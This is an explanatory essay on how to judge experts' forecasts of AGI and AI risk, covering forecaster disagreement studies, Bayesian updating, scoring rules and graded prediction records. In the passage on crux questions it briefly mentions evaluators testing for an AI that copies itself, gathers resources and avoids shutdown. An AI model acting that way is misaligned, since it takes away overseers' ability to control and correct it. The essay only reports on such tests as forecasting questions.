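*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Eleven were concerned about AI, and eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. They read, debated online and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

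| Group | Median probability at the start | Median probability at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this overstates the effect of the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them were reacting to the news, saying that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock, since at the end each group could summarise the other's best arguments well.

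The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They came up with about 250 and made forecasts on 33. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only 1.2 points.

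Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons. The groups disagreed about a question that runs to 2100, and what happens by 2030 may reveal little about the answer. The participants may have missed better indicators. They may also have pictured the same event differently, so that one group found an AI "resisting shutdown" alarming while the other considered it a technicality. Unlike the other group, the sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments.

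Another of their explanations is mathematical. Today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, so someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can expect at most a 10% chance of ever going above 1%. Likewise, a sceptic who gives AGI by 2029 a 2% chance can expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 20%. Most such sceptics will never make a large revision, even if they reason perfectly. An observer should therefore be more concerned with whether the initial 2% was justified than with why it hasn't changed.

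A separate, earlier tournament led to a less charitable conclusion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters hardly moved either side, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. They consider this puzzling if people were updating on the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less puzzling if people look for confirmation when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they note that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones.

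Both explanations depend on the predicted date being far away, and Legg's and Kurzweil's dates no longer are. In 2009, it was fair to say that little evidence could yet bear on 2028. With about two years left, each year's results should count for a good deal, and events could soon embarrass an expert. An unchanged date was therefore easier to excuse in 2009 than it is now. The studies were about risk rather than arrival dates, but the 22 participants also disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

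Scientists who test their disagreements together don't often change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. One objected that scientists' prior beliefs "are not relevant for science". Not yielding to a critic is normal, so it is weak evidence that an expert is unusually stubborn.

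It is more useful to find out what the expert thinks drives progress. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compared AI optimists and pessimists from a popular podcast and traced most of their disagreements to different causal models and forecasts, and to different ideas of what intelligence and control are. Two people can accept the same benchmark result and draw opposite conclusions if one thinks more computing power is enough and the other thinks a missing idea is holding AI back.

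### Questions to put to the expert or the record

Four questions help separate good reasons from bad ones. The table shows invented answers for an expert who gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

| Question | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would have changed the date? | "If AI can run a month-long software project alone by the end of 2027, I'll go to 80%. If it can't, I'll go to 30%." | "Something fundamental would have to change." |
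| What did you expect by now? | A dated list from an old post, including items that failed | "More or less what we've seen." |
| What has surprised you? | "Coding improved faster than I expected and robots improved more slowly. For my definition, coding matters more." | "Nothing. It's all on schedule." |
| Are your reasons the same as before? | "No. I used to rely on brain research, and I now rely on how models improve with computing power. That alone would give me 2030." | A new argument for the same year, with no mention of the old one |

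The first answer is good partly because we can check it. If the expert thinks the software project has a 40% chance of succeeding, the average of the two later forecasts is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%, which matches the expert's current forecast, as it should. An expert who would go to 80% after a success but stay at 50% after a failure has made a mistake, because the average is then 62% and the current forecast should already be 62%. People often describe only the news that would strengthen their view, so it is worth asking about both outcomes.

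"Nothing has surprised me" is a worrying answer from someone with a forecast like Legg's, who needs a surprise to justify staying at 50%. It is more acceptable from Kurzweil, provided he can point to old predictions that were specific enough to have failed. An expert who has been surprised should also say how the surprise affected the forecast. Admitting that language models were unexpected but leaving every probability unchanged is an incomplete answer.

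If an expert's reasons change but the date does not, the expert may have chosen the new reasons to fit the date. Suppose an expert drops one argument and adopts another that could equally well have pointed to any of twenty years. The chance that the new argument gives a date within a year of the old one is 3 in 20, or 15%. If the expert worked backwards from the date, a match is almost certain. A match is therefore nearly seven times as likely if the expert is defending the date as if they honestly recalculated it. For this reason, it is worth asking Kurzweil why one of his accounts has hardware matching the brain in 2019 and another in 2029.

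The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* is a good example of how to explain a date. The forecasters gave the most weight to how much AI speeds up coding, because they had a clearer idea of how large the speed-up would be once AI could do all the coding, and because its growth was closer to exponential. They acknowledged that the length of task an AI can complete is easier to measure, and said its main advantage over company revenue was that it measures coding ability more directly. Readers can work out from these reasons which news should change the forecasters' dates. The dates could still be wrong, but it would be hard for the forecasters to ignore contrary evidence without someone noticing.

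The four experts have answered these questions in public with mixed success. Legg answered the question about expectations well in his December 2011 post. He predicted that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. But the only thing he named in that post that would upset his date was a disaster such as a nuclear war, not any result in AI research. Kurzweil's remark that he sees no reason to adjust 2029 is a poor answer by itself, because he doesn't say what would count as a reason.

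Marcus is clearest about what would change his mind, because his five tests define what AI would have to do to prove him wrong. They give less guidance on how his confidence should change before AI has passed three of them. Brooks has admitted in print that he did not foresee language models, which is more than many forecasters do. He should also explain why that surprise doesn't affect his dates for robots that understand people.

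Answers that an expert wrote down before the events are much better evidence than answers given in an interview today. Anyone can claim to have expected what has already happened, and even an honest expert can misremember. Legg misremembered his forecast by about ten years, with no sign that he meant to mislead. An observer who can question the expert should ask for the documents first and use the conversation to fill the gaps.

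In the earlier example, an unchanged date and a yearly review left odds of 2 to 1 that the expert had stopped weighing evidence. If the expert can also produce specific expectations from years ago and a list of what has surprised them since, and this is four times as likely from someone who still weighs evidence, the odds become 1 to 2 and the probability falls from 67% to 33%. A fluent explanation in an interview might be only 1.5 times as likely from someone who still weighs evidence, and if the expert offers nothing else, the probability would still be 57%.

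## Scoring the claims that have already fallen due

Readers can also use an expert's old documents to check how often the expert has been right. The main dates that Kurzweil, Legg and Brooks predicted are still ahead, but all three also made smaller predictions, many of which have fallen due. How accurate these predictions are judged to be depends heavily on the scoring rule and on who applies it.

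### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In his 2011 interview, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018. It did not arrive, so he scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 on that question, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who had said 50% would score 0.25. (The forecasting tournament described earlier used a version that counts the error on both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.)

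The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. Todd gave a 7% chance that by December 2027 AI would solve a mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each. AI solved one in September 2026, so he scores −ln(0.07) = 2.66. A forecaster who had said 50% would score 0.69.

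The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. If Todd had said 1% instead of 7%, his Brier score would have risen only from 0.86 to 0.98, but his logarithmic score would have risen from 2.66 to 4.61. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic score, which no later success can offset.

Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event is 70% likely. If they say so, their expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 90% to sound more impressive, it is 0.25.

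Neither rule works on a date given without a probability. If Kurzweil's "2029" means a 100% chance of AGI by then, his Brier score will be 0 or 1. If it means 50%, he will score 0.25 whatever happens. The observer has to supply the probability, so the score partly measures the observer's guess. We can still count how many years before or after 2029 AGI arrives, but we can't tell whether Kurzweil was too confident. Brooks's "no earlier than" dates also lack probabilities.

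### Scoring against other forecasters

Interim claims are one way to score a forecaster before the main date. Another is to measure how far the forecaster is from a panel of skilled ones. If the panel's probability p is right, a forecaster who says q can expect a Brier score of

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term is the same for everybody, so the forecaster closest to the panel has the best expected score. If a panel gave minimal AGI a 30% chance by the end of 2028, Legg's 50% forecast would carry a penalty of 0.04 and a sceptic's 5% forecast a penalty of 0.0625. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a related method, rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts on questions that nobody can check for decades.

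This method is only as reliable as the panel. Most forecasters in 2011 expected AGI much later than Legg did, so a panel would have scored him badly then. It would score him better now only because other forecasters have moved closer to his prediction. If the whole panel underestimates AI, anyone who doesn't will score badly. Claims that have fallen due are therefore better evidence, provided someone grades them fairly.

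### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

*How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) grades 147 predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided the book's 2009 predictions into 172 statements and had volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a site called Youtopia, graded them separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with volunteers recruited through *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. He asked them to judge the predictions against the world as it was in 2019, not when they answered.

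| Who graded | Year predicted | Number of claims | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 78% entirely, 8% "essentially" | 2%, with another 12% partly right |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

Kurzweil's score for his 2009 predictions is about twice the score Armstrong's volunteers gave them. The "essentially correct" category, which covers predictions he expected to come true within a year or a few years, accounts for only 8 points of the 44-point gap. Most of the rest comes from his generous reading of predictions he graded as entirely correct.

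For example, he had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct because people carried phones and music players in their pockets and clipped them to their shirts. He marked "most portable computers will not have keyboards" correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He graded this "essentially correct", counting a printer on the desk and noting that chips with several cores would soon raise the total. A reader of Armstrong's results objected that a chip with several cores is still one computer.

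Kurzweil was also flexible about dates. He had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and he defended this by pointing to an IBM machine due in 2012, arguing that the book made predictions for decades, not years. Yet he told Lev-Ram (2017), in *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, that 78% of those predictions were right "exactly to the year". When she asked for one that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009, then added that this prediction was "not completely wrong" because experimental cars existed.

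The score also depends on how an assessor divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. Counting the halves separately gives a 50% success rate, even though the second was hardly a prediction, while counting them together gives a failure. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil had earlier made a list of 108 predictions from the same book, and that 94% of them were entirely or essentially correct.

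The independent grades also have weaknesses. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that the volunteers came from LessWrong and Reddit's futurology forum. Some may not have known which new products existed. If several predictions depended on one piece of hardware, its absence made them all false. Nobody asked ordinary people in 1999 to predict the same things, so we can't say how much better Kurzweil did than they would have. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far above chance for claims this specific, and called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) came to a similar conclusion, but Armstrong led both projects, so it is hardly a separate confirmation.

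Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse, but applying that result to AGI requires care. The 34 volunteers' answers were unanimous on only five statements, all of them false claims about virtual reality or projecting people's presence at a distance. One reader who had followed both sets of predictions thought Kurzweil expected too much change in hardware and biology but did much better on software such as speech recognition and translation. If that is right, his overall score understates how well he foresaw AI. But this is one reader's impression, and testing it would require regrading the AI statements separately.

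Some readers suspected that Kurzweil was right about what would happen but expected it too soon. Suppose his predictions for 2009 mostly came true by 2019. If everything arrives ten years late, AGI arrives in 2039 instead of 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expected, it arrives in 2059. The record for 2009 fits both equally well. I would not apply either correction to AGI, because the average delay across headsets, computer chips and education has little to do with language models.

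Kurzweil's grading rules matter more for his main prediction. He accepted that if a machine failed the Turing test in 2029 and passed it in 2033, he would lose his bet with Kapor, but he argued that his vision would still be "essentially correct", since his critics thought he was wrong by centuries. This is the "off-on-timing" defence again, though he has a point about his critics. It would help anyone planning around 2029 to know that Kurzweil would regard a pass in 2033 as a success.

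### Legg's "proto-AGI"

Legg's prediction of an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years fell due at the end of 2019. It is easier to grade than most of Kurzweil's because Legg listed what the system would do. It would learn to see, hear, move and use language, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the end of 2019, separate AI systems had learned each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them in one system. The closest match came in May 2022, when DeepMind, Legg's own company, published Gato, a single neural network that could caption images, hold a simple conversation, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but couldn't process sound. The prediction failed on a strict reading and came true about two and a half years late on a generous one. Legg said he expected to see such a system, so his prediction missed its date even if, as some readers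 have argued, a laboratory could have built one by 2019 with enough effort.

Simply marking Legg's prediction false would discard evidence, because its late success still supports his timeline over a much later one, though less strongly than success on time would have. Suppose that someone who expected AGI in about 2028 would have given the proto-AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2019 and a 25% chance of arriving in the three years after that. Someone who expected AGI in about 2060 might have given each period 15%. An arrival in 2022 is then about 1.7 times as probable on the early view as on the late one (25 ÷ 15), while an arrival by the end of 2019 would have been four times as probable (60 ÷ 15).

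In his 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he also expected supercomputers to reach 10^18 calculations a second in 2020, as measured by LINPACK, the test behind the standard ranking. They reached it in 2022. He thought computers were heading for 10^20 before 2030. El Capitan, the fastest machine on the standard ranking in 2025, scored about 1.8 × 10^18, so LINPACK scores would have to rise more than fiftyfold. However, 100,000 modern chips can already reach 10^20 in principle with the less precise arithmetic used to train AI. A grader should use LINPACK, since Legg did, but speed in that less precise arithmetic is more relevant to AI.

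Legg also guessed that within ten years learned models would become powerful enough to fill the role of the brain's cortex in an AGI. He was right that models that learn to predict sequences would become very powerful, and GPT-2, an early large language model, appeared in 2019. But none of the methods he named became the basis of today's systems, and the claim about the cortex can't be checked until an AGI exists. His interim claims were mostly right about the direction of research and about two or three years early. There are only three or four of them, without probabilities, which is too few to calculate a correction to his 2028 prediction.

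### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has graded his 2018 predictions every January, and in the latest scorecard he concluded that they had held up well but were a little too optimistic. Most of them name an earliest date, which makes them easy to get right. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027. They made up less than 8.5% in 2025, so the prediction is safe, but he had expected far more electric cars than there are.

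Brooks's predictions about self-driving cars deserve more credit because other people were promising the opposite. He keeps a list of twenty forecasts that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen have fallen due, and by his reckoning none came true. Brooks does less well when he predicts that something will happen by a given date. He expected space tourists to be making short flights more than once a week by 2026, and they aren't. He also expected some major city to reserve a district for driverless cars by 2031, and he now says this prediction is in grave danger.

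The most disputed grade concerns Waymo, Google's robot taxi company. Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers at any location in a large American city before 2032. He admits that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But he doesn't count it as driverless, because people give the cars instructions remotely when they get stuck. One critic replied that remote help is a small part of a service far more advanced than any earlier driving aid, and that Brooks had left himself room to claim success on a technicality. A defender answered that in 2018 everyone understood "driverless" to mean no human help.

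Brooks has not applied his definition of "driverless" consistently. In his summer 2026 review, he agreed to count services with remote operators when grading another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach fifty large American cities before 2028. Waymo planned to be in only ten by the end of 2026, so the looser definition did not hurt him there. The same definition would probably make his 2032 prediction wrong, although he also says Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. A strict reading of "driverless" helps Brooks just as a loose reading of "computer" helps Kurzweil, which is a good reason not to let forecasters grade themselves.

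He also graded seven predictions before their dates had passed, marking the one on space tourism wrong and the other six correct. One of the six was that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He is probably right, since he knows of no reliable demonstration of even one of these tasks. But his early grade is a new forecast about the next eighteen months, and an observer should leave the grade blank until those months have passed.

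Few of these predictions test Brooks's views on machine intelligence, but one does. He predicted that a conversational agent with long-term context, and without obvious repeated patterns, would reach laboratories no earlier than 2023 and the public in about 2025. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and gained a memory of earlier conversations in 2024. So Brooks was about right, or a year too cautious, on a question much more relevant to AGI than electric cars are.

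### How well recent AI forecasts have done

The best recent test is a survey by the forecasting site AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results. Most respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

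| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
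| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the starting figures went out of date before many people had answered, when OpenAI's o3 model raised SWE-bench Verified to about 72% and FrontierMath to 24%. The forecasts for those benchmarks were therefore less remarkable than they look. The large error was in the revenue forecast, partly because its starting figure was old. But even someone who knew the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19 billion.

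The respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% every time would have scored. The respondents predicted test scores much better than they predicted how OpenAI would rate its models based on those scores.

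Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and 70% for Cybench, but only 58% for revenue. Other forecasters have been more overconfident. Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges with a 90% chance of being right, and on one question about a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half could be correct.

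Forecasters with later timelines made larger errors, mostly by predicting dates that were too late. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 made a bigger error. Their median forecast for AI solving a Millennium-type problem was about 2054, but it happened in September 2026, 28 years earlier than that and less than two years after they answered. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted this, and that Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

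In October 2026, Todd reviewed the previous eighteen months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and AI experts somewhat less. He had underestimated it too. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it scored 94% by September 2026. He thinks one mistake was to assume that scores rise by equal steps. When ability grows steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% can be followed by one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. He judged that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months took between six and eighteen.

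These failures share a cause. Progress sped up after 2024, so everyone who had extrapolated the older trend predicted too slow a pace on every question. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by 2026.

The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared each measurable prediction with events and calculated a pace, where 100% means that AI advanced as fast as the scenario predicted and 50% means half as fast. It estimated the overall pace at about 65%. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, when they had more data. The scenario had expected AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

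A small change in the grade moves the later dates by months. In the scenario, AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. The choice of average affects the grade as much as the new data did. Lifland and Kokotajlo's 65% is an average over categories of prediction, while a simple average over all the individual predictions was already 75% in February.

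### Why a good record may say little about the main date

In the 2025 survey, respondents with short timelines were no better at predicting the next year's AI than those with longer ones. They should have been better if their timelines came from a better understanding of AI. On the benchmark questions, respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 scored −0.014 on average, and those who expected it later scored +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the gap is tiny, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance 39% of the time if the groups were equally good.

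This happened because people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take several decades. They disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. If both expect a score of 80% and AI gets 80%, neither has a reason to change his mind about AGI.

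Under the logarithmic score, the difference between two forecasters' scores on a question is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their views. If one gives an event 60%, the other gives it 15%, and it happens, they score 0.51 and 1.90. The difference is 1.39, which is the logarithm of 60 ÷ 15, or 4. If they had said 70% and 65%, the ratio would be only 1.08. Legg needs a ratio of 2.7 to justify his unchanged 50%, and reaching it would take fourteen such successes in a row. They would also have to be independent, which benchmark scores seldom are.

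The survey's respondents had fairly similar timelines, with 90% expecting such machines by 2040, but a wider comparison shows differences. AI Digest's respondents had a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Todd, answering the Forecasting Research Institute's panel months later, gave 32% for the end of 2026 and was still more bullish than most of the panel. Researchers who expected AI to take until 2054 to solve a Millennium-type problem did even worse. The interim record is therefore decent evidence against dates in the second half of the century, but it is little help in choosing between 2028 and 2035.

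### Choosing claims that separate rival timelines

Anyone who wants to test an expert's date should look for questions that the expert and a rival now answer very differently. This table uses invented probabilities for two forecasters, one who expects AGI by 2029 and another who expects it after 2045.

| Claim for the end of 2027 | Early view | Late view | Likelihood ratio if it happens | Likelihood ratio if it doesn't |
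|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes 80% on a new mathematics benchmark | 85% | 80% | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| Leading AI companies' revenue doubles in a year | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| AI keeps a company's accounts for six months with no human corrections | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 |
| A tenth of American office workers are unemployed | 10% | 2% | 5 | 0.92 |

The last two claims have the same ratio if they come true, but mass unemployment probably won't happen on either view, and its absence would be almost no evidence for either. We can allow for this by averaging the logarithm of the ratio over both outcomes, using the early forecaster's probabilities. The average is 0.51 for the accounts, 0.08 for unemployment and less than 0.01 for the mathematics benchmark, so the accounts are about six times as informative as unemployment.

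The accounts do well because they test the point in dispute, which is whether AI can manage untidy tasks. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidy, with clear goals and quick feedback. RE-Bench sets AI separate machine learning problems, whereas a real research project may involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. People with long timelines often accept that AI will master tidy tasks but doubt that it will manage untidy ones. Patel summed up the dispute when he wrote that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict.

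Revenue is a rough measure of usefulness, since customers don't usually keep paying for something that doesn't help them. In 2025 it grew about 4.8 times, faster than even the survey's bullish respondents expected, which counts against the view that usefulness was lagging. But companies may also pay for AI they are only trying out, or for help with coding alone, so revenue can grow quickly while AI remains poor at most jobs. A claim that AI will do a whole job without help is a clearer test, because its result is harder to attribute to other causes.

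By this standard, most of the graded predictions are weak evidence about AGI. Someone who thought AGI was a century away could have agreed with Kurzweil about lighter laptops and with Brooks about electric cars. Legg's prediction of proto-AGI is much more useful, because someone in 2011 who expected AGI in 2060 would have had little reason to expect one learned system to see, talk and move a robot arm by the early 2020s.

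Both sides need to write down their probabilities before the result is known. Otherwise, if AI succeeds in keeping a company's accounts, a sceptic can decide that bookkeeping was always a tidy task, and if it fails, an optimist can decide that the company's records were unusually messy.

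## Consulting the record of long-range forecasts

Interim claims test only the expert who made them, and Legg has made only three or four. An observer can get more data by checking how other people's long-range forecasts turned out. The base rate, which is the share of similar cases that ended a certain way, gives the observer a starting probability to adjust for whatever is special about the expert.

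### How the comparison class changes the starting point

The choice of which cases count as similar can change the starting probability, or base rate, tenfold. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts of which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and test one. Their 1988 list had 21 candidates, and three (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared and tested weapons within 25 years, a base rate of 14%. If the list had covered all 200 or so countries, including unlikely candidates such as Iceland and Fiji, the base rate would have been 1.5%.

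Both figures are correct, and they lead to the same answer if the observer adjusts them properly. Suppose that six countries had an active weapons programme in 1988, all of them on the list of 21, and that the six included the three future nuclear powers. Within the list, a programme has a likelihood ratio of 6, because all three future powers had one and so did 3 of the other 18. This changes the odds from 3 to 18 to 1 to 1. Among 200 countries, only 3 of the other 197 had a programme, so the ratio is about 66, and the odds of 3 to 197 also become 1 to 1. Combining the starting odds from one group with the likelihood ratio from the other would give the wrong answer.

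AGI has not arrived, so we can't count how many forecasters of each kind named the right year. The observer has to guess how much to adjust for the kind of forecaster, so the choice of comparison class affects the answer much more.

### The first forecasts of human-level AI

People usually compare long-range AI forecasts with a short list of famous failures. Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, traced many of them to their original sources and concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, made their predictions in those years, and the roboticist Hans Moravec made his later.

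| Forecaster | Original wording | Made | Due | Wait so far ÷ predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | Machines capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1960 | 1980 | 3.3 |
| Minsky | "Within a generation … the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | 1967 | About 1997 | 2.0 |
| Moravec | "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010" | 1988 | 2010 | 1.7 |

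The last column is an unreliable way to correct other forecasts, because it reflects when people made their predictions as well as how badly they reasoned. Simon's figure is larger than Moravec's partly because he made his prediction 28 years earlier, so his error has had longer to grow. Applying Simon's figure to Kurzweil's forecast turns thirty years into at least 99 and puts AGI no earlier than 2098, while with Moravec's figure AGI could arrive in about 2051.

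The quotations need the same checks as Legg's and Kurzweil's. Lists of failed predictions tend to date Simon's sentence to 1965, when his *The shape of automation for men and management* appeared, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

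That defence is weaker than it looks, because Simon made a separate claim about what machines would be technologically able to do, and that claim failed. Comparative advantage explains how people could keep some jobs even if machines were able to do all of them. It depends on relative productivity, so a lawyer who types faster than any secretary still does better to hire one.

A more extreme quotation is probably unreliable. In Life magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said a robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), the catalogue on the Boys Who Cried AI site, still lists the quotation among Minsky's failed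 predictions. Moravec's wording in the table comes from the same catalogue, which misquoted Legg, so anyone relying on that wording should check it against Moravec's book.

Revising a forecast did not guarantee a better one. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would overtake human scientists in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years. That range ended in 2004 without such a machine.

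Less famous researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50 years. The last group has not been proved wrong. Someone who knows only the famous quotations will think early experts were much more optimistic than they were.

Until AGI arrives, every prediction of it that falls due has to be wrong, so a 100% failure rate doesn't tell us whether the forecasters were skilled. The same was true of predictions of flying machines until the first one flew. The early failures do show that leading researchers can be confident and still be wrong by decades. This justifies a wide range around any expert's date, but it doesn't tell us how much later the middle of the range should be.

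### Armstrong and Sotala's database

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger sample. Two researchers had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster gave AI a 50% chance of arriving, or a group's median answer. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged.

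By these rules, Legg's 2009 range of 2018 to 2036 becomes 2027, which is close to his actual median. The rules work less well on vague statements. As AI Impacts pointed out, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably express the same belief, but the second could count as a range, which would make its date 50 years earlier.

The predictions often differed by fifty years or more. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of 62 predictions by supposed experts (34%) and 13 of 33 by everyone else (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no different from other people.

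This comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts found that a column taken to show whether each forecaster was an expert actually recorded how each prediction was justified, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. Kurzweil, Brooks, Moravec and Good appeared on both sides of the comparison, because each had justified one prediction by authority and another in some other way. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation, and AI Impacts calculated a median year for each group.

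| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median year (predictions since 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups now look quite different, although the last two medians come from only six people each. Sotala, replying to AI Impacts, accepted the error but argued that experts are still poor at predicting AI, because they contradict one another, many of their past predictions failed, and psychologists would not expect expertise to develop at such a task. His first reason is strong, since people who disagree by fifty years can't all be right. The second has the flaw already described. The third depends mainly on feedback, because a weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, while most people who predict AGI never find out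 how they did.

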